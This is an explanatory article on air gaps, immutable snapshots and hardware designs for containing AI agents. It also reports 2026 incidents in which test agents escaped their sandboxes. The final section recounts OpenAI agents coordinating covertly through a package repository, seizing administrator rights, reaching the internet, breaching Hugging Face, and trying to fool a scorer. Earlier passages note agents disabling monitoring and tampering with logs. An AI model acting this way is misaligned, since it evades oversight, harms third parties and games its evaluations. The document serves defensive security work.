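# Air gaps and immutable state snapshots as containment measures for advanced AI systems

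## What air gaps and state snapshots are, and what they protect against

An air gap physically separates a computer or network from every outside network, with no wired or wireless link between them. Armed forces, stock exchanges and other organizations have long kept sensitive machines this way, and staff carry data across on a disk or USB stick. A state snapshot is a copy of everything an engineer would need to restore a running system to its state at a given moment. The snapshot is immutable if it is stored so that nobody can change or delete it until a fixed date.

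In AI safety, air gaps and state snapshots are containment measures that let developers run or test a system they do not yet trust while limiting the damage it can do. An air gap limits what the system can reach, and a snapshot preserves its state at a given moment so that engineers can restore it and investigators can work out what happened. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got past the network isolation around them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) adds that follow-up audits found some agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs, which is probably the clearest reason to want a record that the system cannot alter.

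### The parts of an AI system and where they run

A language model is physically a set of files containing its weights, the learned numbers that define it. A large model's files typically take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. They do nothing until an inference server (a computer with graphics processors or similar chips) loads them, takes in text and computes what comes next. While it works, the server also keeps intermediate values for the text it has already processed (the KV cache). The model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. After answering a request, the server can discard everything except the weights, so a bare model retains nothing from one request to the next.

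The agent harness is an ordinary program that lets such a model act by calling it in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and the text so far, then checks whether the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as a command line or a web browser. If it does, the harness passes the request to the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. An agent's memory is usually a set of files or a database where it saves notes for later steps or sessions.

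*Scaling Managed Agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes two designs for where these parts run. At first, Anthropic's engineers put the harness, the session log and the working environment into one container, an isolated compartment on a shared computer. If the container failed, the session was lost. Code that the model had written also ran beside the access credentials. The engineers then separated the parts. The harness now runs outside the container, the model's code runs in a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs), the log is stored separately, and the credentials are kept where code in the sandbox cannot reach them.

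The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar division in Inspect, its software for testing models. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing* explains that a tool call begins in the main evaluation process, and only the work it sets off, such as a shell command, needs to happen in the isolated environment.

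The parts of an AI system can be in different places. The sandbox may have no internet access while the harness runs on an ordinary office network and the weights are in a data centre abroad, so any claim that a system is isolated has to specify which parts are isolated. The boundary between the parts can also fail. AISI expects that sandboxed agents may one day try to get at Inspect's own code through injection attacks, in which crafted output makes the receiving program do something unintended.

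### What counts as an air gap

The usual technical definition of an air gap requires that two systems have no physical connection and that any data transferred between them be moved by hand. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, an association of browser makers and the firms that issue website certificates, discussed this wording on a mailing list in 2022. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes it from a message by a colleague, who suggested adding "or wirelessly" to the first requirement. Without those words, a laptop with its network cable unplugged but its WiFi on might qualify.

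Data still crosses an air gap when a person carries updates and test material in and results out.

Vendors and journalists use the term more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists three types: a system in its own physical environment, a system that may share a rack with others but not a network, and a "logical" air gap, which separates systems within one network by means such as encryption and access rules. Only the logical type doesn't meet the definition, because it is a form of network segmentation, in which software settings divide one physical network into zones. Cables still connect the zones, so a wrong setting or a flaw in a firewall can rejoin them, whereas somebody has to plug something in to reconnect an air-gapped machine.

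A sandbox also differs from an air gap in that software usually enforces it and it often has permitted connections. AISI grades sandboxes on three axes: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the model can contact over the network. An air gap concerns only the third. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points out that some researchers also use "sandbox" for an environment that a language model imitates, in which no real command runs. For containment, the relevant meaning is real isolation of running code.

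The allowlist is the set of permitted connections, which may include a software repository or the service that runs the model. Each entry connects the agent to a machine that usually has other connections. AISI tested an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox that blocked all external network access except through internal proxies, which relayed the agent's requests to language models. The researchers asked the agent to find out what it could about its situation. It identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, pieced together part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and drew up a timeline of the institute's research. Some of the clues were domain names in the network configuration and in security certificates. The agent did not escape the sandbox, but the test suggests that even a short allowlist can leave a good deal of information exposed. Removing the proxies would not have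 fully solved the problem, because an agent can read names in a local configuration file without a connection.

A one-way link, or data diode, is related to an air gap but lets data travel in one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with nothing that could send a signal back. It can be set up to let logs out and block everything coming in, or to let updates in and block everything going out. The hardware fixes the direction, so a diode is much harder to subvert than a firewall rule. But data moves through it automatically, so a network with a diode is not air-gapped in the strict sense.

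### What a state snapshot contains

A full snapshot of an AI agent includes the weights, the context, the memory files, the sandbox's disk and running processes, and the harness with its settings. In practice, a snapshot is complete if engineers can restart the system from it and the system continues from the same point.

A log is the record most often confused with a snapshot. Anthropic's session log is append-only (the software can add entries but not rewrite them) and covers every model call, tool call and result. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* claims that "a whole run can be reconstructed" from it. That seems fair for crash recovery, since a new harness reads the log and continues from the last event. But an investigator may need information that the log doesn't contain. If the agent starts a background process in its sandbox, the log will show the command and the text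 it returned, but not the process's memory or the files it writes an hour later. When a container fails in Anthropic's design, the harness can have a new one built from a standard recipe, but the new container won't include what the agent left in the old one.

The log also differs from the context window. Anthropic explains that a harness may summarise or drop older messages to save space, so the model can have much less text available at a given step than the full history. Anyone asking why an agent did something at step 400 needs to know which text was in the window at that step.

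A backup is a copy of data that an organisation keeps so that it can get a service running again if it loses the original. It usually covers files and databases, and newer copies often replace older ones. A snapshot taken during an incident makes a bad backup because restoring it also restores whatever had gone wrong.

A training checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training, generally along with the other values needed to resume training. Many agents can run from the same checkpoint, which contains none of their conversations, files or processes. Since the weights do not normally change while an agent runs, a state snapshot can refer to a stored checkpoint by its cryptographic hash instead of copying the weights every time. The hash is a short value computed from the file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes.

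### The three flows that containment must stop

One flow is the model's weights, or copies of the model, leaving the site. An outside intruder, an employee or the agent itself could take them. Whoever obtains the weights can run the model on other hardware without the developer's monitoring, and a shutdown at the original site does not stop that copy.

A model can also act on outside systems while its weights stay where they are. For example, an agent with a command line and a network connection can break into a remote server. Sending commands takes very little bandwidth, so limiting the volume of outgoing data does little to prevent this, though it might catch someone copying hundreds of gigabytes.

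In the last flow, instructions or resources from outside reach the agent. A web page may contain hidden text that redirects the agent, other agents may send it messages, or it may obtain passwords, attack tools or extra computing power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes checks that outside evaluators could make at AI companies, addresses many of the same risks. The checks include what can leave an agent's environment, whether anyone would detect an escape, which infrastructure and data agents can actually reach, and whether they could obtain computing power that nobody granted them.

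A complete air gap closes the network route for all three flows at once. Partial measures tend to treat them separately, but the flows are hard to separate. A connection meant only for downloading software, for example, still has to send requests, and a request can carry data out in the name of the requested file.

The air gap therefore acts before harm occurs. Even if an agent breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the underlying computer, it has no network path to anyone else. A snapshot is mostly useful after an incident, when engineers need a clean state to restore and investigators need evidence. It blocks nothing during the incident. Its one use beforehand is to let evaluators reset the test environment to a known clean state between runs, which removes whatever the agent left in the parts they restore. However, any snapshot that includes the model's weights is another copy of them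 to guard.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2010, well before there were AI agents to contain, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof singularity", in which people would create the first superhuman AI inside a simulated world, let nothing out, and study it before deciding whether to give it access to the real one. He concluded that a truly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is useful only if someone observes it, and observing it lets information out. People would also have to keep information from leaking in, since a system that understood them could talk its observers into releasing it. He still thought imperfect versions were worthwhile for early systems.

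Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) approaches Chalmers's problem from computer science. It defines the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposes a protocol for a more secure environment, claiming only that the protocol might delay harm. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, still calls secure long-term confinement unlikely.

Alfonseca et al. go further in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, arguing that total containment is impossible in principle. They assume that a superintelligence includes a program able to run any program a universal computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which they hold to be impossible in theory as well as in practice. The argument bears on any scheme that has to predict what a system will do. It does not directly count against an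 air gap, which removes a communication path without predicting behavior, but it does count against expecting a test inside the gap to certify that an arbitrary system is harmless.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. The system can still affect the world through its answers, because people act on them.

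James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy brought the subject closer to practical computer security, first in a paper of 2016 and then in a more detailed one a year later. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, did not present containment as a lasting solution. They wanted it as a tool for testing systems while researchers worked on making them safe in other ways. They sorted measures by what developers would put up with:

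- Light containment is cheap and convenient, like firewalls and virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer).
- Medium containment adds modest costs. One example is preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
- Heavy containment is meant to withstand a superintelligence at almost any price, for instance by limiting its output to a few yes/no answers in shuffled order.

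Their list of mechanisms starts with physical isolation, "aka airgapping", and continues with safe programming languages, operating system restrictions, virtual machines and emulating a processor instruction by instruction. They advised combining as many of these categories as feasible, because every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years.

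Developers can disconnect a system from outside networks in a laboratory, but an air gap does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems, or the hardware against lasting modification. Even without an outside connection, an agent that gains administrator rights on a sealed cluster can rewrite the file containing its own scores, switch off the monitor, or plant code in a device's firmware that survives a reinstallation. In the worst case, the developers trust the falsified test results and connect the system themselves.

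This seems right, and it is a reason to add to the air gap rather than remove it. Snapshots provide part of what is missing, because an earlier copy of the scores and logs can expose a later change, but only if the agent's stolen rights don't extend to the copies.

### A running example

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new agent can break into a company's network. It sets up servers in a locked room, removes their wireless hardware, and connects them by cable only to each other. Some servers hold the weights and run the model, and one runs the harness. Others run virtual machines that together imitate a small company, with staff computers, a mail server and a database containing the file the agent has to steal. One machine scores the test, another monitors it, and a separate storage unit receives snapshots at set points. An operator types the task at a console in the room and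 carries the results out on a disk.

The layout follows what Babcock and colleagues expected. The machines are in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet, and each runs a highly privileged enforcement program beside the untrusted AI process. The test resembles a real one cited in *AI Code Sandboxes*, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. In runs with models up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best run completed 22 steps on a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

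*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviewed two incident records from 2026 and concluded that an evaluation's security claim should cover scope, egress (traffic leaving the protected network), privileges, telemetry, stop conditions and responsibility for the response. In the example, the scope is only the imitation company, and there is no egress. The agent starts with an ordinary user account on one virtual staff computer. The telemetry consists of the harness log and a recording of all internal network traffic. Any attempt to reach the servers beneath the virtual machines is supposed to pause the run, and a named engineer is on duty to respond.

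Suppose that partway through, the agent finds a flaw in the virtual machine software and takes control of the server underneath, and the automatic pause does not trigger. The agent still has no route to the internet, but the server is cabled to the scoring machine, the monitor and the servers that hold the agent's weights.

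## How an air gap around an AI system is built and checked

In the running example, the agent has taken over a server. How much harm it can do from there depends on which machines the builders put in the room before the test, how they connected them, and how they let data in and out.

Two documents cover these choices in detail. The US research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL5 could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began turning SL5 into requirements for building such a system. Both documents are mainly about preventing theft of the weights, but confining the model requires many of the same walls, cables and locks.

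### What has to sit inside the boundary

An air-gapped system has to work without any outside links, so the engineers start by listing every service that the model, the harness and the staff use during a normal run. They then either host each service inside the air gap or do without it.

The sealed room needs accelerators (the chips that run the model) and storage for weights, logs and snapshots. An agent also needs tool servers, which carry out the commands in the model's replies. It can't search the live web, but a server can offer stored copies of selected pages. Agents that write code frequently install software packages, so the laboratory copies a package repository onto a local server, known as a mirror. Without a mirror, somebody will probably ask for an outside connection to download packages, which would break the air gap.

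Identity systems, which check passwords and issue the certificates machines use to identify each other, are easy to overlook. Many companies rent them from a cloud provider, but if the sealed machines depend on a rented service, nobody can log in once the network is disconnected. The identity system therefore has to run inside the air gap. So does the monitoring system, preferably on its own hardware, because a monitor that shares a server with the agent is compromised if the agent takes over that server.

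Putting all of this on one internal network creates the weakness in the running example. Thiergart and colleagues instead divide the air-gapped network, placing systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference, in smaller zones called Weight Enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Research experiments that a model generates and runs itself take place outside the enclave, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges.

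Under this plan, the laboratory would have run the imitation company outside the enclave. The agent could still have broken out of its virtual machine, but it would then have faced a boundary that accepts requests for the model and limits how much data comes back. The plan helps less with the scoring machine and the monitor. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI, so a laboratory has to work out for itself how to separate those two.

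The enclaves are also called "air-gapped subnetworks", which is looser than the strict definition because each enclave receives code and answers requests over a managed link to the wider internal network. Only the outer boundary is meant to have no connection to outside networks.

### Radios and management links

Next, the builders remove the parts that could make a connection without a cable. At SL4, RAND recommends that staff remove WiFi modules, antennae, cameras, speakers and audio boards, and either remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy. At SL5, they must do this physically rather than by changing a setting, which an agent with administrator rights could reverse.

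Most servers also contain a small second computer, the management controller, which lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. It usually has power whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off, and often has its own network port, so a server can look disconnected but still be reachable. Existing security standards may not cover such links well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that operators start from a proven set of controls and document where management networks and the links between accelerators need extra ones.

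In the sealed room, the builders could leave the management ports unplugged and walk over to a machine when it hangs, or they could connect the ports to a separate console in the room. Connecting the ports to the agent's network would be a serious mistake, because an agent that reached a management controller might be able to reinstall the monitor's software.

Cooling units, power equipment and door systems may have remote connections too, often for the vendor's engineers. RAND's network access rules cover every device, including printers and thermostats.

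### One-way links and transfer stations

Some data has to cross the air gap during a run, and more has to cross before and after it. The builders should decide how each kind of data will cross before anyone urgently needs to move it.

A data diode works well for logs. At SL4, RAND wants monitoring logs that nobody can edit, and suggests sending them through a diode to a separate network with no other connection. In the running example, an agent that took over the monitor could stop sending entries or send false ones, but it couldn't change entries that had already crossed the diode. The receiving side can't acknowledge anything, so the sender never learns whether an entry arrived, and engineers usually send the same data more than once to compensate.

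Where data has to go both ways, or someone has to check its content, builders use a guard, a device between two networks that inspects each item and passes only what its rules allow. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the more advanced filters of this kind are generally not available off the shelf. At SL4, RAND recommends keeping the device very simple, to give an attacker less to exploit. Every interface to the weights goes through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and supports little more than a request for the model's output.

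Software updates, test material and other incoming files go through a transfer station, which in the SL5 draft is a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Each file stays there while automated tools screen it and people review what the tools flag. Staff also record which version of the screening tool examined which data, so they can rescan old files when the tool improves.

The screening covers ordinary malicious code and content aimed at the model, such as poisoned training data or text that tries to redirect an agent. Thiergart and colleagues concede that reliably detecting content aimed at the model is an open research problem and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. So a transfer station probably stops known malware, but a laboratory should assume that some hostile text will get through.

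### Doors, people and the physical switch

Anyone who can enter the room can carry something in or out, or plug something in. The SL5 draft requires an entrance vestibule with two interlocking doors, at least two authorised people present at all times, and a continuous escort for visitors. Starting at SL4, RAND bars phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area around the machines. At SL5, it adds frequent (e.g. weekly) inspections for drill holes, unfamiliar devices and replaced cables.

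RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting it that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Confinement is another reason to keep the number low, because the model might persuade anyone who talks with it.

The last part of building an air gap is a way to disconnect machines that does not depend on software. In the running example, the automatic pause failed. If the pause command travels through the server the agent controls, the agent can block it. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe the same problem in robotics, where a software stop waiting behind a blocked message queue does not provide an independent physical boundary. They call for tests that inject delayed and out-of-date commands, record how the safety relay responds, and check that recovery does not silently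 restore the system's authority.

An air-gapped room has no outside network connection to cut, so the useful switches are inside. One should disconnect the agent's tool servers from the weights, the scoring machine and the monitor, and another should cut the power. Both should work by opening a circuit and be within reach of the engineer on duty. Cutting the power, unlike disconnecting the servers, erases the machines' memory, which investigators may need.

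### The Guillotine proposal

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building supervision and disconnection into the computer itself. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, shares processor cores and caches with the programs it supervises. This sharing creates side channels, through which a program can infer what the hypervisor is doing from effects such as small differences in timing. Mickens and colleagues worry that a malicious model could use these leaks to study its confinement and find a way out.

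The proposed design has two separate sets of processor cores. Model cores run only the model's code. Hypervisor cores run only the supervising software and have their own memory, and no physical connection lets the model cores read or write it. A hypervisor core, however, can pause a model core, inspect and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. It can also prevent the model from creating or rewriting executable code, which is meant to block self-improvement. That restriction seems incomplete, since a model could still write a script for an interpreter that is already loaded, and the processor treats a script as data.

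The model reaches everything else through ports, which the hypervisor grants one device at a time. To send data over a network, for example, the model writes a request into a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. That core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the network card, puts the result in the shared memory and signals back. The model never operates the device directly, so the hypervisor can record every input and output. The model uses graphics processors the same way, and these do most of the computation in running a large model. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to operate but do not estimate by how much.

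Before anyone loads a model, a control terminal checks the machine by remote attestation, in which the hardware supplies a cryptographic proof of its identity and the software it is running. The terminal sends the model only to genuine Guillotine hardware with a valid hypervisor. People also have to inspect the machine regularly for tampering and new parts, because a model might persuade a technician to add hardware.

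The design has six isolation levels:

| Level | What the model can do | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Send and receive through its supervised ports | Everything runs |
| Probation | Use only what the control terminal permits, possibly with extra logging | Everything runs |
| Severed | Use no ports | Model cores keep their power, so the hypervisor can examine their memory |
| Offline | Nothing | All cores are off, and the network and power cables are disconnected but intact |
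| Decapitation | Nothing | As in Offline, but with damaged cables that staff must replace |
| Immolation | Nothing | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or similar means destroys the hardware and surrounding equipment |

Seven administrators control the isolation level. At least five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it. The hypervisor can request a stricter level but never a looser one. A model would have to persuade five administrators to loosen its isolation. It would also need five to prevent a tightening, because any three can order one. The drawback is that three mistaken or dishonest administrators can shut down a working system.

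The hypervisor cores and the control terminal also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes to Offline. This would have helped in the running example, where the pause depended on something noticing the intrusion and sending a command, because a loss of heartbeats disconnects the machine without either step.

Guillotine is not an air gap at its first two levels. A machine at the Standard level can have network connections, and its security certificate identifies it as a Guillotine system so that other computers can treat it with suspicion. It refuses connections from other Guillotine machines so that models cannot improve each other. The design protects the machine that runs the model, whereas the agent in the example broke out on a tool server. Guillotine could cut off the model's commands to that server, but a program the agent had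 left running there would keep running.

A bigger weakness is that Guillotine relies on a detector to recognise misbehavior. The system goes offline without the detector's help if a heartbeat is lost or an internal check in the hypervisor fails, but a model could misbehave without causing either. If the detector misses that misbehavior, the system stays at Standard unless the administrators step in. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and only sketch how one might work, for instance by filtering outputs or watching the model's internal computations.

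The Guillotine paper describes a design and reports no prototype. The design needs processors with special features and a hypervisor mathematically proven to be correct. However, a laboratory could adopt the voting rule, the heartbeats and the physical switches with existing equipment.

### What RAND's higher levels require

RAND first mentions an isolated network at SL3, the level for resisting criminal groups and insiders, as one of several options. Engineers may work freely with the weights on an isolated computer or network if its external connections are disabled and nobody can carry storage devices in or out. Alternatively, the organization can keep a connection and either restrict what researchers can do with the weights or limit the total output, for example to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.

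At SL4, which is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state hackers, the weights may be stored only on systems that are physically isolated from the outside world except for a few defined connections. Hardware such as low-bandwidth cables limits the total output through those connections, for example to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second.

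Such a limit hinders theft, but an agent could still send commands to a remote server because the limit allows a page of text every couple of seconds. RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits even as a defense against theft. Some considered them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

SL5 allows weights to be stored in two ways, one of which is on a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves this network, including paper documents, and no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave per month. The data must be encrypted and carried on devices that hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and RAND suggests optical discs. If the system breaks down, staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to repair it.

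The monthly cap of 50 gigabytes protects a model less than the model's full size suggests. RAND advises organizations to assume that a thief would copy only 4 bits of each weight, since models still perform decently at that precision. A one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight would shrink to 250 gigabytes, which a thief could take out in five months without exceeding the cap. Protecting a model of that size therefore depends mostly on the human review.

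The other way is to use a specialised tamper-proof device that holds the weights, runs or fine-tunes the model, and cannot output the weights. RAND expects public services to use such devices, because a service that customers reach over the internet cannot run in complete isolation. It knew of no such device, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### The SL5 draft standard

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the work of the SL5 Task Force, which was founded a year earlier. The task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip makers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take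 years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

It goes further than RAND in describing how a company could do research inside the gap. The isolated network may cover several sites, including offices, so that staff don't all have to work in the data centre, but each Weight Enclave must stay within one facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. To save bandwidth, a company could process results inside the enclave and release only summaries, or send out a plan for an experiment and let a less capable model carry it out.

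The lines between sites are the weak point. Each has two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. But a long line runs through places the company doesn't control, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such lines can withstand a state attacker. A laboratory that wants a strict air gap should probably keep everything at one site.

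The draft also does not set the bandwidth caps or specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The company's own security chief would certify the facility, and the task force is unsure how much assurance that provides compared with government accreditation.

### Large models on classified networks

Governments already run large models on networks with no internet connection. Microsoft disclosed in May 2024 that it had deployed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files there but did not learn from them. In January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced plans to run an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory intended to move to a classified network.

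These projects suggest that isolation is technically feasible for a large model. The model can produce answers without the internet if someone brings in the weights and supplies the surrounding services locally. The SL5 draft bases its construction rules on those for rooms where US agencies handle classified intelligence, including continuous walls, no windows where safety codes allow, and shielding against radio signals.

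A classified network is meant to keep its data secret from outsiders. Its operators generally treat the model as a tool for cleared staff, not as a possible attacker. Such a network can also connect many offices, so a misbehaving model might reach a large number of sensitive computers without crossing the gap. A laboratory that wants to confine a model needs a small network with little of value on it. The classified deployments are good evidence that a model can run behind an air gap, but they provide little evidence that the gap would hold against a model trying to get out.

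### Checking that the gap is closed

The first check is physical. Two people compare the network diagram with the room, follow every cable to both ends, and account for every port on every machine, including the management ports. They open a sample of machines to confirm that the radios have been removed, and sweep the room for wireless signals. At SL3 and above, RAND calls for routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, for example monthly.

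To check the software, RAND recommends keeping a read-only "gold image" (a hashed copy of all software relevant to security) and frequently comparing the running software with it. Remote attestation provides similar evidence about what a machine loaded when it started, but neither method can detect an extra cable.

The most direct way to test an air gap is to try to get out. At SL4, RAND calls for a program inside the protected setup that continually tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet, and a human team that starts from the server holding the weights and looks for less obvious routes. In the running example, the testers should also start with administrator rights on the servers that host the virtual machines, because the agent ended up there.

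A failed escape attempt is weaker evidence that the air gap works than it appears. The test program might have failed because of a bug, so the testers should first run it on a connected machine and confirm that it reaches the target. They should also watch for its messages at the receiving end, since a message can get out even when no reply comes back. The result covers only the routes the testers thought to try.

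A test also shows only whether the gap holds while the test is running. Suppose the room passes every check on Monday and the agent runs from Tuesday to Thursday. On Wednesday a technician connects a laptop for 20 minutes to fix a disk fault. On Friday the diagram is still correct, and a second test finds no connection. Misconfigured test environments, which contributed to the failures of 2026, pose the same problem, because the documents can describe a closed system while the real one is open.

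Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox by its parts, including the system under test, the boundary, the monitors, the means of intervention and the preserved evidence. A claim about the system then needs a description of these parts, to show what the boundary was supposed to be, and a preserved record of the run, to show whether the boundary was in place at the time.

They add a rule for combining evidence. Reviewers list every dimension *d* whose failure would invalidate the claim *D*, and grade the evidence *e(d)* for each as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim can be no better supported than its weakest necessary dimension:

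L(D) = min e(d), taken over every dimension *d* that *D* needs.

Evidence that is too unclear to grade counts as absent. A laboratory claiming that "the agent had no route to the internet during the test" might have excellent logs of the agent's behavior and a thorough inspection from Monday. But if it has no evidence about the state of the connections from Tuesday to Thursday, the claim is unsupported. The rule limits what the laboratory can claim, and doesn't estimate the probability that the gap held. This seems right because a single cable could make the claim false.

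Singh and colleagues give their top grade for containment only when the boundary and the means of intervention have been tested. The supporting documents include network diagrams, firewall rules, access records and tests of the safety switches. Singh and colleagues warn that paperwork should not replace technical validation, so a signed statement that the room was isolated would not be enough.

In the running example, a useful record would include the status of every network port throughout the run, the door log, the results of the escape program at regular intervals, and the time and reason for any change to the equipment. The agent now controls a server cabled to the monitor, so the machines should send these entries through a diode as they create them. Otherwise the agent might be able to alter the evidence that the gap was closed.

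## How containment failed in 2026 when some connections stayed open

In late July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. None of the agents was behind an air gap. OpenAI let its agents use an internal service that could reach the internet, and they used it to get online themselves. In the tests Anthropic disclosed, which involved the security company Irregular, internet access was on by mistake. AISI had switched it on deliberately.

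Only OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet. The others used a connection that was already open, so a stronger sandbox with the same connection would have made no difference. Press accounts tended to treat these incidents as the same kind of event. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), for example, describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as breaking through a sandbox to reach the internet.

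### OpenAI: a way out through a permitted service

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the network separately. Containers requested software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package repository that OpenAI hosted inside its research environment, instead of contacting public package sites. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the aim was to permit necessary installations while reducing direct access to the outside.

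Unlike the mirror in an air-gapped laboratory, Artifactory could fetch material from outside on request, so agents with no internet connection could send requests to a machine that had one.

Agents began misusing Artifactory months before the attack that made the news. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time.

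On June 26, agents in a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline, built a new one, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

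On July 9, an agent took full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then went through Artifactory instead. OpenAI uses the term "transitive paths" for routes that let a system with no connection of its own get out through another system that has one.

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used passwords and access tokens that people had accidentally exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20.

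Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research organizations, examined the agents' behavior for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board they had built inside Artifactory. About 700 took part in the attack.

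Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it.

### What an air gap would have changed at OpenAI

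A complete air gap would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face and kept the agents away from the exposed passwords. On July 19, agents obtained published attack code for a known flaw in Linux and adapted it to take over one of OpenAI's servers. Without a connection, they would probably have had to write that code themselves. That would have been slower, but given what they did to Artifactory, they might have managed it.

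Agents in a separate run that day gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud and created new internet-facing entry points, potentially exposing some internal systems to outside traffic. This incident is the clearest case for a physical gap over a software one, because administrator rights don't let an agent physically connect a cable.

An air gap would not have stopped the agents from working together. METR points out that Artifactory is not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and that agents could post messages with only the permissions they needed to install packages. They could have used it as a message board just as easily if it had run on an air-gapped server.

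It also would not have prevented the June takeover of Artifactory, the outage, or the July 9 takeover of the virtual machines beneath the sandboxes, which all happened on the company's internal network. It would have blocked one other attack, at least in the form the agents used. They uploaded an altered copy of a trusted test component to an account on an outside service, then tricked Artifactory into fetching it and storing it under the trusted name. This could have given an agent control of the machine it was supposed to attack, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the altered copy.

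Cooperation made the agents more capable. According to METR, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gave the others information. If a laboratory tested one agent behind an air gap and found that it could not take over the scoring machine, it would still know little about what a thousand copies could do on the same network.

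Cooperation also carried over from one run to another. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. Resetting only the sandboxes between runs leaves such material in place. Engineers also need to restore every shared service from a clean copy, or give each run its own read-only package store so that agents can't leave anything there for later runs.

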